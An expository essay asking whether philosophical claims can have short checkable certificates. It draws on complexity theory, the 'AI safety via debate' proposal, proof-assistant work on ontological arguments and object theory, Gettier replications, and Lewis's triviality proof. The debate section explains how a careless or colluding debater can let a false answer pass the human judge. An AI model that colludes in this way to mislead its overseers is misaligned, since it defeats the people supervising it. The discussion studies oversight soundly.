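# Whether philosophical claims admit short checkable certificates of correctness

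## What a certificate is and what a philosophical one would have to do

Computational complexity theory is the part of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In this field, a certificate is short evidence that lets someone confirm an answer with far less work than finding it would take. People who have read the same philosophical arguments about free will or the basis of morality still disagree, even though arguments seem like they should do the same job as certificates. Perhaps nobody has written down the right certificate yet, or perhaps claims of this kind cannot have one.

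The idea is easiest to see with a number. Is 91 composite, that is, a product of two smaller whole numbers? Anyone who doesn't know can try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Anyone who hears "7 and 13" needs a single multiplication. The pair 7 and 13 is a certificate for the claim that 91 is composite. At this size the saving is trivial, but it grows fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of numbers about 400 digits long, whose factors nobody knows and nobody is likely to find with present equipment. If someone did supply the factors, a laptop could confirm them at once. (The example is a little too kind in one respect. Since 2004 mathematicians have had a fast method for deciding whether a number is prime or composite without producing any factors. Finding the factors is the part that seems hard.)

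The prover supplies the certificate, and the verifier checks it. The prover can be arbitrarily powerful and doesn't have to be trusted, while the verifier is limited and relies only on the check. A good check is complete and sound. Completeness means that true claims can pass. If a number is composite, for example, the prover can offer two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it. Soundness means that false claims cannot pass, or can pass only with small probability. Since 97 is prime, no prover can offer two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 97. Outside arithmetic, soundness is much harder to establish than completeness, because it has to cover everything a dishonest prover might try.

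### Finding, checking, and claims that there is nothing to find

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a polynomial-time verifier can check. Every problem in P is also in NP, since the verifier can solve the problem itself and ignore the certificate.

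The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than going through the possible groups of 300, and there are far too many to check. But if a prover supplies 300 names, the verifier only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

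Now suppose that no such group exists. The obvious evidence is a list of every group of 300 with a missing friendship marked in each, but that list is too long to write down, let alone check. Problems of this kind belong to coNP, the class whose "no" answers have short certificates. Sivakumar (2009), in *Polynomial Hierarchy*, describes NP as the case where an easily verified proof exists and coNP as the case where all proofs fail. The standard examples are claims about logical formulas. The claim that some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula has a short certificate, namely the assignment, but nobody knows how to produce a short certificate in general for the claim that no assignment satisfies it.

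A "for every" claim can turn out to have a short check once someone understands its subject well enough. For example, the claim that 97 has no divisors other than 1 and itself is about every candidate divisor, and the 2004 method confirms it quickly. Complexity theorists suspect that many "for every" claims have no short check, but they have not proved it. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P and NP differ, because a fast algorithm for solving a problem gives both "yes" and "no" answers quickly.

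A verifier who can ask questions can sometimes do better. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes a case in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). The wizard Merlin wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of 10,000 points are different, and not one network with its labels shuffled. There are too many ways of shuffling the labels to check them all. Instead, Arthur secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and asks Merlin which one he started from. If the networks are different, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same, Merlin can only guess, and his chance of answering 20 such challenges correctly is below one in a million. The test is complete, and it is sound up to that small probability, provided that Merlin cannot see which network Arthur picks. The test convinces Arthur but gives him nothing he could use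 to convince anyone else.

### Where P versus NP stands

Certificates would lose much of their point if they were as easy to find as to check. The formal version of this question, whether P = NP, was still open in early December 2026. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". He argues that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, and that nobody has good tools for proving a "for every" claim that broad. On 25 November, in a blog post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson had written that for the first time he felt such a proof was "not far".

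Aaronson had just seen Anthropic and OpenAI publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, in which a computation may only add and multiply. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not carry over to P versus NP, because algebraic computations of this kind could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Aaronson and Fortnow agree about what a proof of P ≠ NP would show, though not about how soon one will come.

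The gap between finding and checking is therefore a conjecture, and part of what people assumed about its size has turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the best-known NP problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the new algorithm is still far from polynomial and gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman's. It changes even less in practice, because the algorithm is still exhaustive search on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider worked out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

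Formal proofs fit the same pattern, which is one reason to think that arguments might. Aaronson's essay describes a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, which proposed the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a fixed formal system. A verifier can check a proposed proof line by line in polynomial time. Finding one by brute force means searching about 2ⁿ strings, which for n = 1,000 would take longer than the universe will last. If P = NP, a machine could find a proof of any theorem that had a reasonably short one. AI systems now find many such proofs anyway, which Fortnow admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he did not foresee. If anything, this makes certificates more useful. The VP ≠ VNP proof came from an AI system, and people could accept it early because Lean, a proof-checking program, had verified it.

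### A ladder of claims, and a debate for each rung

"There is an x" and "for every y" can also alternate. In chess, "White can force mate in two" means that there is a White move such that for every Black reply there is a White move that gives mate. The claim that some definition of knowledge has no counterexamples also combines the two. Stating the definition may take one line, but that line is not a certificate, because the rest of the claim covers every case anyone could think of.

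Each extra alternation moves a claim up one level in what complexity theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. P is at the bottom, NP and coNP are on the first level, and claims of the form "there is an x such that for every y" are on the second, in the class written Σ₂P. If the number of alternations may grow with the size of the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could replace the innermost "there is" or "for every", then the next one out, and so on, so every level with a fixed number of alternations would equal P. Even then, PSPACE might be larger than P.

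Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, matched these rungs to the length of an argument between two parties. They wanted to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for a person to assess directly. In the zero-sum game they proposed, two systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

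Irving and colleagues use the example of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge prefers it. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The table lists this exchange alongside the complexity classes they assign to debates of each length.

| Statements | Form of the claim | Class | Holiday debate |
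|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The judge can tell unaided | P | The judge chooses alone |
| 1 | There is an x | NP | Alice: Alaska |
| 2 | There is an x such that for every y | Σ₂P | Bob: Bali |
| 3 | ... there is a z | Σ₃P | Alice: the passport will be late |
| 4 | ... such that for every w | Σ₄P | Bob: expedited service |
| Grows with the question | Alternation without a fixed limit | PSPACE | The debate runs until one side has no reply |

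The judge's opinion can flip at every line after the first. Bali may look obviously right after Bob's opening answer, and Alaska may look obviously right after the passport objection, but a later line could overturn either verdict. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns, not when the judge feels sure. The debaters also have to stick to a single line of argument. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, since Bali had already beaten Alaska.

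That restriction keeps a debate short even when the full case for an answer is enormous. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is too many for anyone to count one at a time. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of those two figures is also false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then, the judge has only had to add and subtract. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play yields the right answer.

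The record of such a debate is not a certificate, though. If Bob is careless, or wants Alice to win, he can challenge a half where her figure is right, and her false total will go undetected. The record is useful only to a reader who believes that Bob was able to win and was trying to. By contrast, a reader can check the factors of 91 no matter who supplied them or why.

Irving and colleagues say their complexity results are only analogies. In their view, whether debate works with people depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they treat as a question for experiment. Human judgement is also closer to an oracle, a black box that answers questions, than to an algorithm whose code the debaters can inspect, and some theorems about interactive proof fail when the verifier depends on an oracle.

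### What would count in philosophy

A philosophical certificate would have to be short enough to read in a reasonable time and checkable by someone who could not have produced it. It would also have to be impossible to produce for a false claim, so that nobody could write an equally good one for the opposite conclusion.

Plenty of philosophical writing meets the first two, at least in its readers' judgment. The third separates proof from persuasion. Bob's "Bali" was one word long and the judge could weigh it in a moment, but it would have sounded just as good if no passport could have arrived in time. Aaronson draws a related distinction between kinds of proof. On one old understanding, a proof is an explanation that produces certainty in anyone able to follow it. Computer scientists added the notion of a proof as any process that can end in a particular way if and only if the claim is true.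 An argument that convinces every careful reader is a proof in the old sense but may still fail the newer test.

Complexity theorists assign difficulty to infinite families of questions, which they call problems, rather than to single questions. One such problem is "is this number composite?" asked of every number. A single yes-or-no question is trivial by their measure, since one of two very short programs prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which. "Do people have free will?" therefore has no complexity of its own. An answer to it can have a certificate only if the verifier's rules are fixed beforehand and apply to many philosophical claims, including false ones. If someone built a checker around one favoured conclusion, its acceptance of that conclusion would not be evidence that the conclusion is correct.

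Completeness can be relaxed somewhat, since certificates for even a fair share of true philosophical claims would be much more than philosophy has now. Soundness can be relaxed less, because passing a check is weak evidence if false claims often pass it. Soundness is also much harder to test in philosophy than in arithmetic, where anyone can confirm that 97 has no factors that could certify it as composite. Philosophers have no agreed list of false claims to try a checker on, and some doubt that claims in areas such as ethics are true or false at all.

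Aaronson's essay makes the general case for bringing complexity theory into philosophy. He applies the theory to induction, the Turing test and the puzzle of how someone can know some axioms without knowing everything that follows from them, and says that it doesn't dissolve any of these problems. Whether philosophical claims themselves have certificates is a separate question, and the main views on it differ widely. One is that an argument is already close to being a certificate, because its author can write out the premises and steps so that a machine can check that the conclusion follows. Others think that only refutations can be short, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim but nothing of that size could establish one. Holists hold that a claim is justified by its place in a whole system of beliefs, which rules out a short certificate unless a verifier can judge the whole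 from a few small parts, as certain specially written mathematical proofs allow. The computer engineer Wei Dai has used the ladder itself to express a fourth view, that philosophy is a debate with no fixed number of rounds, in which the next reply may always overturn the verdict.

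## The view that philosophical arguments can be written as checkable derivations

People who hope for certificates in philosophy usually have proofs in mind. If a valid argument is written in small enough steps, a reader who could never have found it can still check it line by line, without needing any insight. René Descartes recommended something like this in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished in the late 1620s. He wanted to reduce an obscure question to simpler ones until he could see the answer to each at a glance, and then work back up in steps that were just as evident. He also saw that a reader who reaches the end of a long argument has to rely on memory for the early steps, and memory can fail. His remedy was to go through the steps repeatedly until he could take in nearly all of them at once.

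Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted a method that would work even for people who couldn't grasp all of it. He imagined an artificial language with a symbol for every basic concept, in which inference would be a kind of arithmetic. Philosophers who disagreed could then pick up their pens like accountants and say "let us calculate". In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (2025), the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and the logician Dana Scott quote Leibniz's hope that people could "reason in metaphysics and morals in much the same way as in geometry". Kurt Gödel, who studied Leibniz for years, shared this ambition. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) describe Gödel's aim as a single system of the sciences resting on an exact theory of metaphysics.

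Leibniz had neither the formal language he needed nor a machine to run it on. Proof assistants such as Lean come closer to providing both. A user writes definitions, axioms and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* (2026) that users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program.

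Isabelle, the proof assistant used in most of the work on philosophical arguments, has a tool called Sledgehammer that passes a statement to outside theorem-proving programs. Users don't have to trust those programs, because a proof they report counts only after Isabelle's own tools reconstruct it. In the terms of complexity theory, the outside program is the prover and Isabelle is the verifier. Another tool, Nitpick, searches for a small model in which the axioms hold and the statement fails.

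A checkable derivation is about as good a certificate as one could want that a conclusion follows from some premises, because a faulty derivation fails the check no matter who wrote it. But not every consequence has a derivation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that in the higher-order logics these tools use, on their standard interpretation, some consequences have none, and the others are not guaranteed to have short ones. The case for certificates in philosophy is that much of philosophy consists of claims about what follows from what.

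### Anselm's argument, with three premises and with one

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist, because otherwise people could conceive of a greater one. In 1991 the philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta wrote this out in logic and found that it needed three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater.
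- If that thing doesn't exist, then something conceivable is greater than it.
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.

The last of these rules out a tie, so Anselm can speak of "the" greatest conceivable thing. Here "there is" covers everything conceivable, and existence is a property that a conceivable thing may lack.

Oppenheimer and Zalta then gave the argument to Prover9, an automated theorem prover. *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that Prover9 found a proof that needed only the premise about existence. They turned this proof into a short argument of their own. Suppose that the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist. Then, by the premise, something conceivable is greater than it. But that can be true only if the phrase "the greatest conceivable thing" refers to something, and if it does, then by definition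 nothing conceivable is greater than the thing it refers to. This is a contradiction, so the greatest conceivable thing exists. In *Computational Metaphysics*, the computer scientist John Rushby shows how tricky phrases like "the greatest conceivable thing" are, using the old example "the present King of France is bald".

The reasoning is valid, but it now depends heavily on one premise. That premise alone implies that there is a greatest conceivable thing, so anyone who doubts that there is one has to doubt the premise too. Oppenheimer and Zalta eventually rejected the argument they had shortened.

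*A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017) describes a fault in the original Prover9 encoding of the argument. Prover9 has no notation for "the x such that", so the phrase had to be paraphrased away. The encoding used one formula both for saying something about "the x" and for saying that there is such an x, which made it too easy for Prover9 to infer one from the other. Paweł Garbacz had noticed some of these problems in 2012. With a more careful paraphrase, Prover9 needs all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid, but it isn't the proof that Prover9 found. A proof checker could not have caught the mistake, because every step of the original proof was correct and the mistake was in what the formulas stood for.

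### An inconsistency in Gödel's axioms

In 1970 Gödel showed Scott a brief sketch of his own ontological argument. Scott soon presented a slightly different version to a seminar at Princeton, without permission, which he says still embarrasses him. Gödel's argument is about "positive" properties, a notion that he left undefined, and it rests on three definitions:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
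- A property is an essence of a being if it necessarily brings with it every property that the being has.
- A being has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something with that essence.

Gödel's axioms include the claims that either a property or its negation is positive, but not both; that any property necessarily implied by a positive property is also positive; and that necessary existence is positive.

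Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo encoded Scott's version of Gödel's argument in 2013. Their theorem provers had no built-in notion of necessity, so they represented each proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "Necessarily p" then means that p is true in every world accessible from the current one. When they encoded Gödel's own version, the theorem prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from it, which they reported in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016).

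The contradiction starts from a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. Trivially, anything with this property has every other property, so by Gödel's definition it is an essence of every being. A being could therefore have necessary existence only if something had the impossible property, so nothing can have necessary existence. That makes necessary existence an impossible property too, and anything with it would also have every other property. Since the axioms make necessary existence positive, it follows that every property is positive, which is a contradiction because a property and its negation cannot both be positive.

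Scott's version avoids the contradiction because he had added that a being must have its own essences. He didn't know about the problem and added the clause just because it seemed natural to him. Nitpick shows that the repaired axioms are consistent by producing a model with one world and one God-like being. The model is a short certificate of consistency, since anyone can check that each axiom holds in it.

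The mathematician Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a minor, fixable bug, and Benzmüller replied in the mailing-list thread *Odifreddi* (2022) that as far as he knew nobody had found it before Leo-II. Both claims seem right. According to Benzmüller and Scott, the philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding it. He remarked that an impossible property would be an essence of everything and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he never said that the axioms contradicted one another. Gödel may have forgotten the missing clause, since his earlier notes contain it.

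The repaired axioms also imply modal collapse, the result that whatever is true is necessarily true, and this problem is harder to fix. Suppose it is raining. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so necessarily, anything God-like has this property. The axioms also imply that there is necessarily a God-like being, so it is necessarily raining. Jordan Howard Sobel derived the collapse by hand long before the computer work, and theorem provers later confirmed it.

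*Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes two ways philosophers have tried to avoid modal collapse. C. Anthony Anderson allowed some properties to be neither positive nor negative in Gödel's sense, and adjusted the definitions to keep the argument valid. The drawback is that there can be several God-like beings, differing only in those neutral properties. Melvin Fitting applied "positive" to the fixed collection of things that have a property, not to the property itself. On his reading, honesty could be positive only if every honest person were honest in every possible world. Isabelle verified that both arguments are valid, and Nitpick showed that neither implies modal collapse. Further experiments showed that the two variants are more similar than they appear, because the positive properties have the same mathematical structure in both once Anderson's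 are restricted in Fitting's way.

Other philosophers don't want to remove the collapse. Srećko Kovač argues from Gödel's texts that Gödel intended it, and Benzmüller and Scott find that reasonable. Benzmüller has also used a proof assistant to look for simpler arguments, and *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) presents one without the collapse. Much of the follow-up work has come from Benzmüller and his collaborators. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, he writes that theologians and philosophers now need to investigate the results.

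### A paradox in Zalta's object theory

Zalta's own theory of abstract objects was a larger test, because it is a whole metaphysical system. In this theory, Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, "exemplifies" being a detective, which means that he has the property in the ordinary way. Sherlock Holmes doesn't exemplify it, since he never detected anything. He "encodes" being a detective, because the stories attribute it to him, and he exemplifies being a fictional character. The theory's main axiom is that for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting the condition.

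This axiom leads to a contradiction if any formula can define a property. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one doesn't exemplify. By the axiom, there is an abstract object that encodes only K. If this object exemplifies K, then it encodes some property that it doesn't exemplify. That property must be K, because the object encodes nothing else, so it doesn't exemplify K. But if it doesn't exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it doesn't exemplify, so it exemplifies K. Romane Clark described this paradox in 1978. Zalta blocked it with a grammatical restriction that prevented formulas about encoding from being used to define properties, so K could not be stated.

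Daniel Kirchner formalized the theory in Isabelle for his master's thesis. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) explains how the paradox turned up again. A basic rule of the theory allows inference in both directions between "a has the property of being such-and-such" and "a is such-and-such". Kirchner and colleagues could not derive this rule for certain properties whose definitions included a phrase of the form "the y such that". They tried assuming the rule in those cases, but the assumption was inconsistent.

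The restriction had a loophole, because it didn't cover formulas inside "the" phrases. Given a property G that everything has, we can define a new property that an object x has if the thing that is identical to x and encodes a property it doesn't exemplify has G. That thing exists only if x encodes a property that x doesn't exemplify, so the new property belongs to exactly the objects that K would belong to, and the old paradox can be derived again.

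People found the paradox by asking why a rule failed in Isabelle, which did not produce the full paradox itself. Zalta then revised the axioms. The theory now allows definitions like K but no longer assumes that every such definition picks out a property. This is the clearest case of a philosopher changing a theory because of a formalisation, although Zalta also helped with the formalisation.

Kirchner and colleagues also had to guard against proving results that don't belong to Zalta's theory. Their Isabelle version represents an abstract object as a set of properties, so Isabelle can prove that an object encodes a property exactly when the property is a member of the object. That is true of the sets, but the theory doesn't include it. To exclude such results, they added a layer in which proofs may use only the theory's own axioms and rules.

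### Language models and the gap between an argument and its encoding

Language models have since made this work much faster. In July 2026 Benzmüller gave a talk in Berlin about three questions that his paper with Scott had left open, mostly about whether steps in Gödel's argument still hold in a weaker logic of necessity. He suggested that current AI systems might help. As he recounts in *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), proofs for the weaker logic followed within a day, but he didn't circulate them because they seemed to depend on terms that name a particular possible world, called nominals. Isabelle's language can express nominals but the language of Gödel's argument can't, so the proofs, though correct, might have been only about the encoding.

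Benzmüller responded by building a certificate for faithfulness. With help from Anthropic's Claude, he wrote a program that reads a finished proof and flags any term that Gödel's language could not express. He ran it on the 427 results in the paper with Scott, and it passed 313 of the proofs. In the other 114, it flagged terms that automated tools had added unnecessarily, and for each of these he supplied a replacement proof that passes.

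He also found new answers to the three questions without nominals, but the proofs were too easy to convince him. Gödel had written that "any number" of positive properties could be combined into another positive property, and the new proofs relied on combining none. Benzmüller changed the axiom to require at least two different properties. The answers still held, although one version of the argument needed a further adjustment.

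Björn Lindheim, working with agents based on Claude Opus 5.5, then exposed a gap in the flagging program by proving a statement using a nominal in a place that the program didn't check. Benzmüller corrected the program. Within days, Lindheim's agents had also used Lean to settle several questions that the paper still listed as open. Even so, Benzmüller had to decide whether "any number" includes zero, because no proof assistant could have settled that.

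Ordinary theorem provers can also now do much of the routine work. Benzmüller moved the whole collection of arguments from Isabelle to Lean, and *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) turns its steps into a benchmark of 294 theorems. Six provers together proved 232 of them within a minute each. They proved none of a further 45 statements that the original paper had refuted or left open. Nitpick had found countermodels to 35 of these, so a sound prover should not prove them. The other ten came from the open questions and turned out to be provable.

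There is less to report in ethics. In one informal trial, Claude produced three new impossibility proofs about moral principles. The person who ran the trial thought one was somewhat interesting but obvious, another got its result entirely from a definition, and the third was a special case of a theorem Amartya Sen proved in 1970. A trial this small is weak evidence about what current models can do, but the complaints were mainly about whether the proofs were worth having, which a proof checker doesn't test.

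Mathematics looks very different. In September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the results fully written out in Lean. Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge hours earlier, and said that they had Lean-verified proofs too, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). De Moura gives a smaller example, in which two mathematicians solved a problem for which Paul Erdős had offered a $1,000 prize, and had ChatGPT write the Lean proof. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can personally check every result they rely on.

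Mathematicians have a faithfulness problem as well. *AIProver* (2026), which is about translating mathematical research into Lean, explains that Lean can certify that the code is well formed and the proof has no gaps, but a judge still has to check that the formal version matches the original. For the proof, this means following the same strategy without new assumptions. The problem is easier in mathematics, though, because mathematicians mostly agree on what a prime number or a smooth function is, and they can reuse definitions that many people have already checked. No definition of "positive" or "greater" is as widely accepted or as well checked.

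Mathematicians also agree on most of their starting points before anyone knows which theorem they will be used to prove. A comment on the blog post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* makes this point against the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that philosophy's methods are not very different from those of other sciences. The commenter writes that philosophy has nothing remotely like the logic and set theory that mathematics has.

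### If these premises, then this conclusion

The main objection to treating derivations as certificates is that a proof assistant certifies only that a conclusion follows from some premises, while philosophers mostly want to know whether the conclusion is true. Gödel's 1970 axioms, for example, contradict one another, so they imply both that God exists and that God doesn't exist, and a proof assistant would accept both derivations. Requiring consistent axioms would exclude such cases but wouldn't answer the objection, since an author can usually find consistent premises for either side of a question.

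A valid derivation can also give a reason to reject a premise, and ethicists deliberately use impossibility theorems this way. Someone who finds modal collapse absurd can take the checked proof as a reason to reject one of Gödel's axioms, while someone who shares Kovač's reading can accept both the axioms and the collapse. Readers cannot consistently be more confident that all the premises are true than that the conclusion is. If five independent premises each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the derivation gives no support beyond that 59%.

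Descartes held that a chain of reasoning must begin with things that anyone can see clearly. Philosophical premises are seldom that clear. "Necessary existence is a positive property" is a short sentence, but nobody can check it at a glance the way a reader can check that 7 × 13 = 91.

People who favour formal work reply that finding out exactly where a dispute lies is already progress. Benzmüller argues that theorem provers can determine facts relevant to a debate, such as which axioms an argument uses and whether they are consistent. For example, philosophers usually stated Gödel's argument in a strong logic of necessity called S5, which left it open to objections to S5. Benzmüller's work with theorem provers showed that the argument needs only a weaker principle, that whatever is true is necessarily possible, so objections to the rest of S5 do not affect it.

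How much progress this is depends on the case. The location of a dispute can change with the encoding, as it did for Anselm's argument, which seemed to need three premises, then one, then three again. Locating the dispute also may not make it any smaller. The one premise in the short version of Anselm's argument implies by itself that God exists, so deciding whether to accept it is almost the same as answering the original question.

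The results that changed people's minds were narrower. One short derivation showed that Gödel's 1970 axioms can't all be true, and another showed that Zalta's theory, as written, needed revising. Readers can accept both results without holding a view about God or Sherlock Holmes.

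## The view that only refutations have short certificates

The contradictions in Gödel's axioms and in Zalta's theory were both refutations. On one view, we should expect short certificates only for refutations, because most philosophical theses are general. "Knowledge is justified true belief", for example, is meant to hold for every person and every belief. A claim of the form "for every x, x is F" is false if a single x isn't F, and a critic who finds such an x can present it as a witness. The defender has no comparable witness, since even a long list of favourable cases doesn't rule out an unfavourable one. Karl Popper built his philosophy of science on this asymmetry in the 1930s.

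General theses would then resemble coNP problems, provided that the counterexample is short and the verifier can easily tell that it is an exception. Looking at a black swan is enough to confirm that it is an exception to "all swans are white", but in philosophy this confirmation can be the hard part.

### Gettier's ten coins

Many philosophers once thought that a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. The three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) convinced most of them that this is wrong. Gettier looked for someone who meets all three conditions but doesn't have knowledge.

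Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith doesn't know it, but he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he believes it on good evidence. But it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, and he based it on the coins in Jones's.

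Smith's belief is the witness. The story stipulates that he holds it and that it is true. To agree that it is justified, a reader has to grant two points that Gettier makes before telling the story. The first is that people can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones getting the job. The second is that if someone is justified in believing a claim and deduces another from it, they are justified in believing that one too. The last step is that Smith doesn't know. Gettier calls this "clear", pointing out that the coins in Smith's own pocket make the belief true, while Smith based it on the coins in Jones's. Gettier has no definition of knowledge to test the case against, since the definition is what he is attacking, so readers have to check this step using their own judgement.

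### Whether readers agree about the witness

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich asked students at Rutgers University about a similar case. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. Thieves recently stole the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. About three quarters of the students with Western backgrounds said that Bob only believes this, but only 43% of those with East Asian backgrounds and 39% of those with South Asian backgrounds did. If these differences were real, some verifiers would accept Gettier's certificate and others would reject it.

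They probably weren't. Stich later joined a larger team, whose paper *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) points out that the two Asian groups had only 23 people each and that everyone read the story in English. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, lists a 2015 study in which Kim and Yuan repeated the car case and found no evidence of a cultural difference.

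Machery and colleagues ran a study in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, in the local languages. In one story, Paul's wife is late home from work, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a woman with her name. The patient is someone else, but his wife happens to be in another hospital. Participants first said whether Paul knew that his wife was in hospital. Later they chose between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know". On the second question, 65% to 95% of participants in each country said that the character didn't actually know, in this story and another like it, with no significant difference between countries. On the first question, only about a third of the Bengali speakers gave that answer. The team suspects that the usual Bengali word for knowing also covers some of what English speakers call believing.

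In a much larger follow-up, *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues presented the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages and analysed answers from 2,230 people. When the question contrasted knowing with only thinking one knows, a clear majority at 23 of the sites said that Paul did not know. The exception was a group of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much. On the plain question, answers were close to an even split at about half of the sites, and at five of them most people said that Paul did know.

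It isn't clear which question is the better test. The plain one may pick up a loose use of "know" that means little more than being sure, and the contrastive one may push people towards denying knowledge, since one of its options describes exactly the mistake in the story. Both studies also left out people who thought the belief wasn't justified, which is reasonable for testing whether people distinguish knowledge from justified true belief. But those people also reject the witness, at an earlier step. The main analysis in the four-country study left out 164 of the 409 people who had understood the stories, because they found a belief in at least one story unjustified.

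Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, added the control that earlier cross-cultural studies had lacked. They wrote each story in several versions, including one where the belief is true by luck and an ordinary one without the luck. In one story Emma picks the only real diamond from a tray of fakes, and in the ordinary version there are no fakes. More than 4,700 people in 19 regions took part. In the lucky versions 57% denied knowledge, but so did 43% in the ordinary versions, so luck raised denials by only 14 percentage points. Answers differed more from story to story. In the lucky versions, 82% denied that Emma knew, but only 40% denied it of Darrel, who correctly identifies an animal surrounded by lookalikes of another species.

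These stories about lookalikes differ from Gettier's own cases, and philosophers disagree more about them. The studies suggest that people in many cultures distinguish knowledge from a true belief that is justified but lucky. They also show that the check is noisy. Two people who multiply 7 by 13 and get different answers can find out who made the mistake, but two people who disagree about Darrel have no similar way to find out.

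Philosophers mostly accepted the refutation and started looking for a better definition. They proposed dozens, but others kept finding counterexamples, and none has won wide acceptance. Some, including Timothy Williamson, concluded that knowledge has no definition of this kind. A few did not accept the refutation. Brian Weatherson, for example, argued in 2003 that a simple and useful theory could be worth keeping even if it conflicts with judgements about some cases, at least until someone has a better one.

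### Lewis's proof about conditionals

Some refutations don't depend on a judgement about a story. How likely is it that if a fair die lands on an even number, it lands on six? Most people would say one in three, since six is one of the three even numbers. This is the conditional probability of a six given an even number. A natural generalisation is that the probability of "if A then B" always equals the probability of B given A, written P(B | A). Philosophers call this Stalnaker's Thesis, after Robert Stalnaker, though Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis Triviality Results*, traces the idea to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti around 1930.

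David Lewis refuted it in *Probabilities of conditionals and conditional probabilities* (1976), or at least showed that keeping it means giving up a lot. His argument assumes that the thesis holds for any reasonable set of probabilities, and so still holds after someone learns something new and updates. It also assumes that A neither guarantees B nor rules it out. Here A → B means "if A then B".

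1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(A → B) is a weighted average of its value if B is true and its value if B is false: P(A → B) = P(A → B | B) × P(B) + P(A → B | not B) × P(not B).
2. Someone who has learned B is certain of B, whether or not A is true. By the thesis, A → B then has probability 1.
3. Someone who has learned that B is false gives B no chance, with or without A. By the thesis, A → B then has probability 0.
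4. So P(A → B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not B) = P(B).
5. But the thesis also gives P(A → B) = P(B | A). Therefore P(B | A) = P(B).

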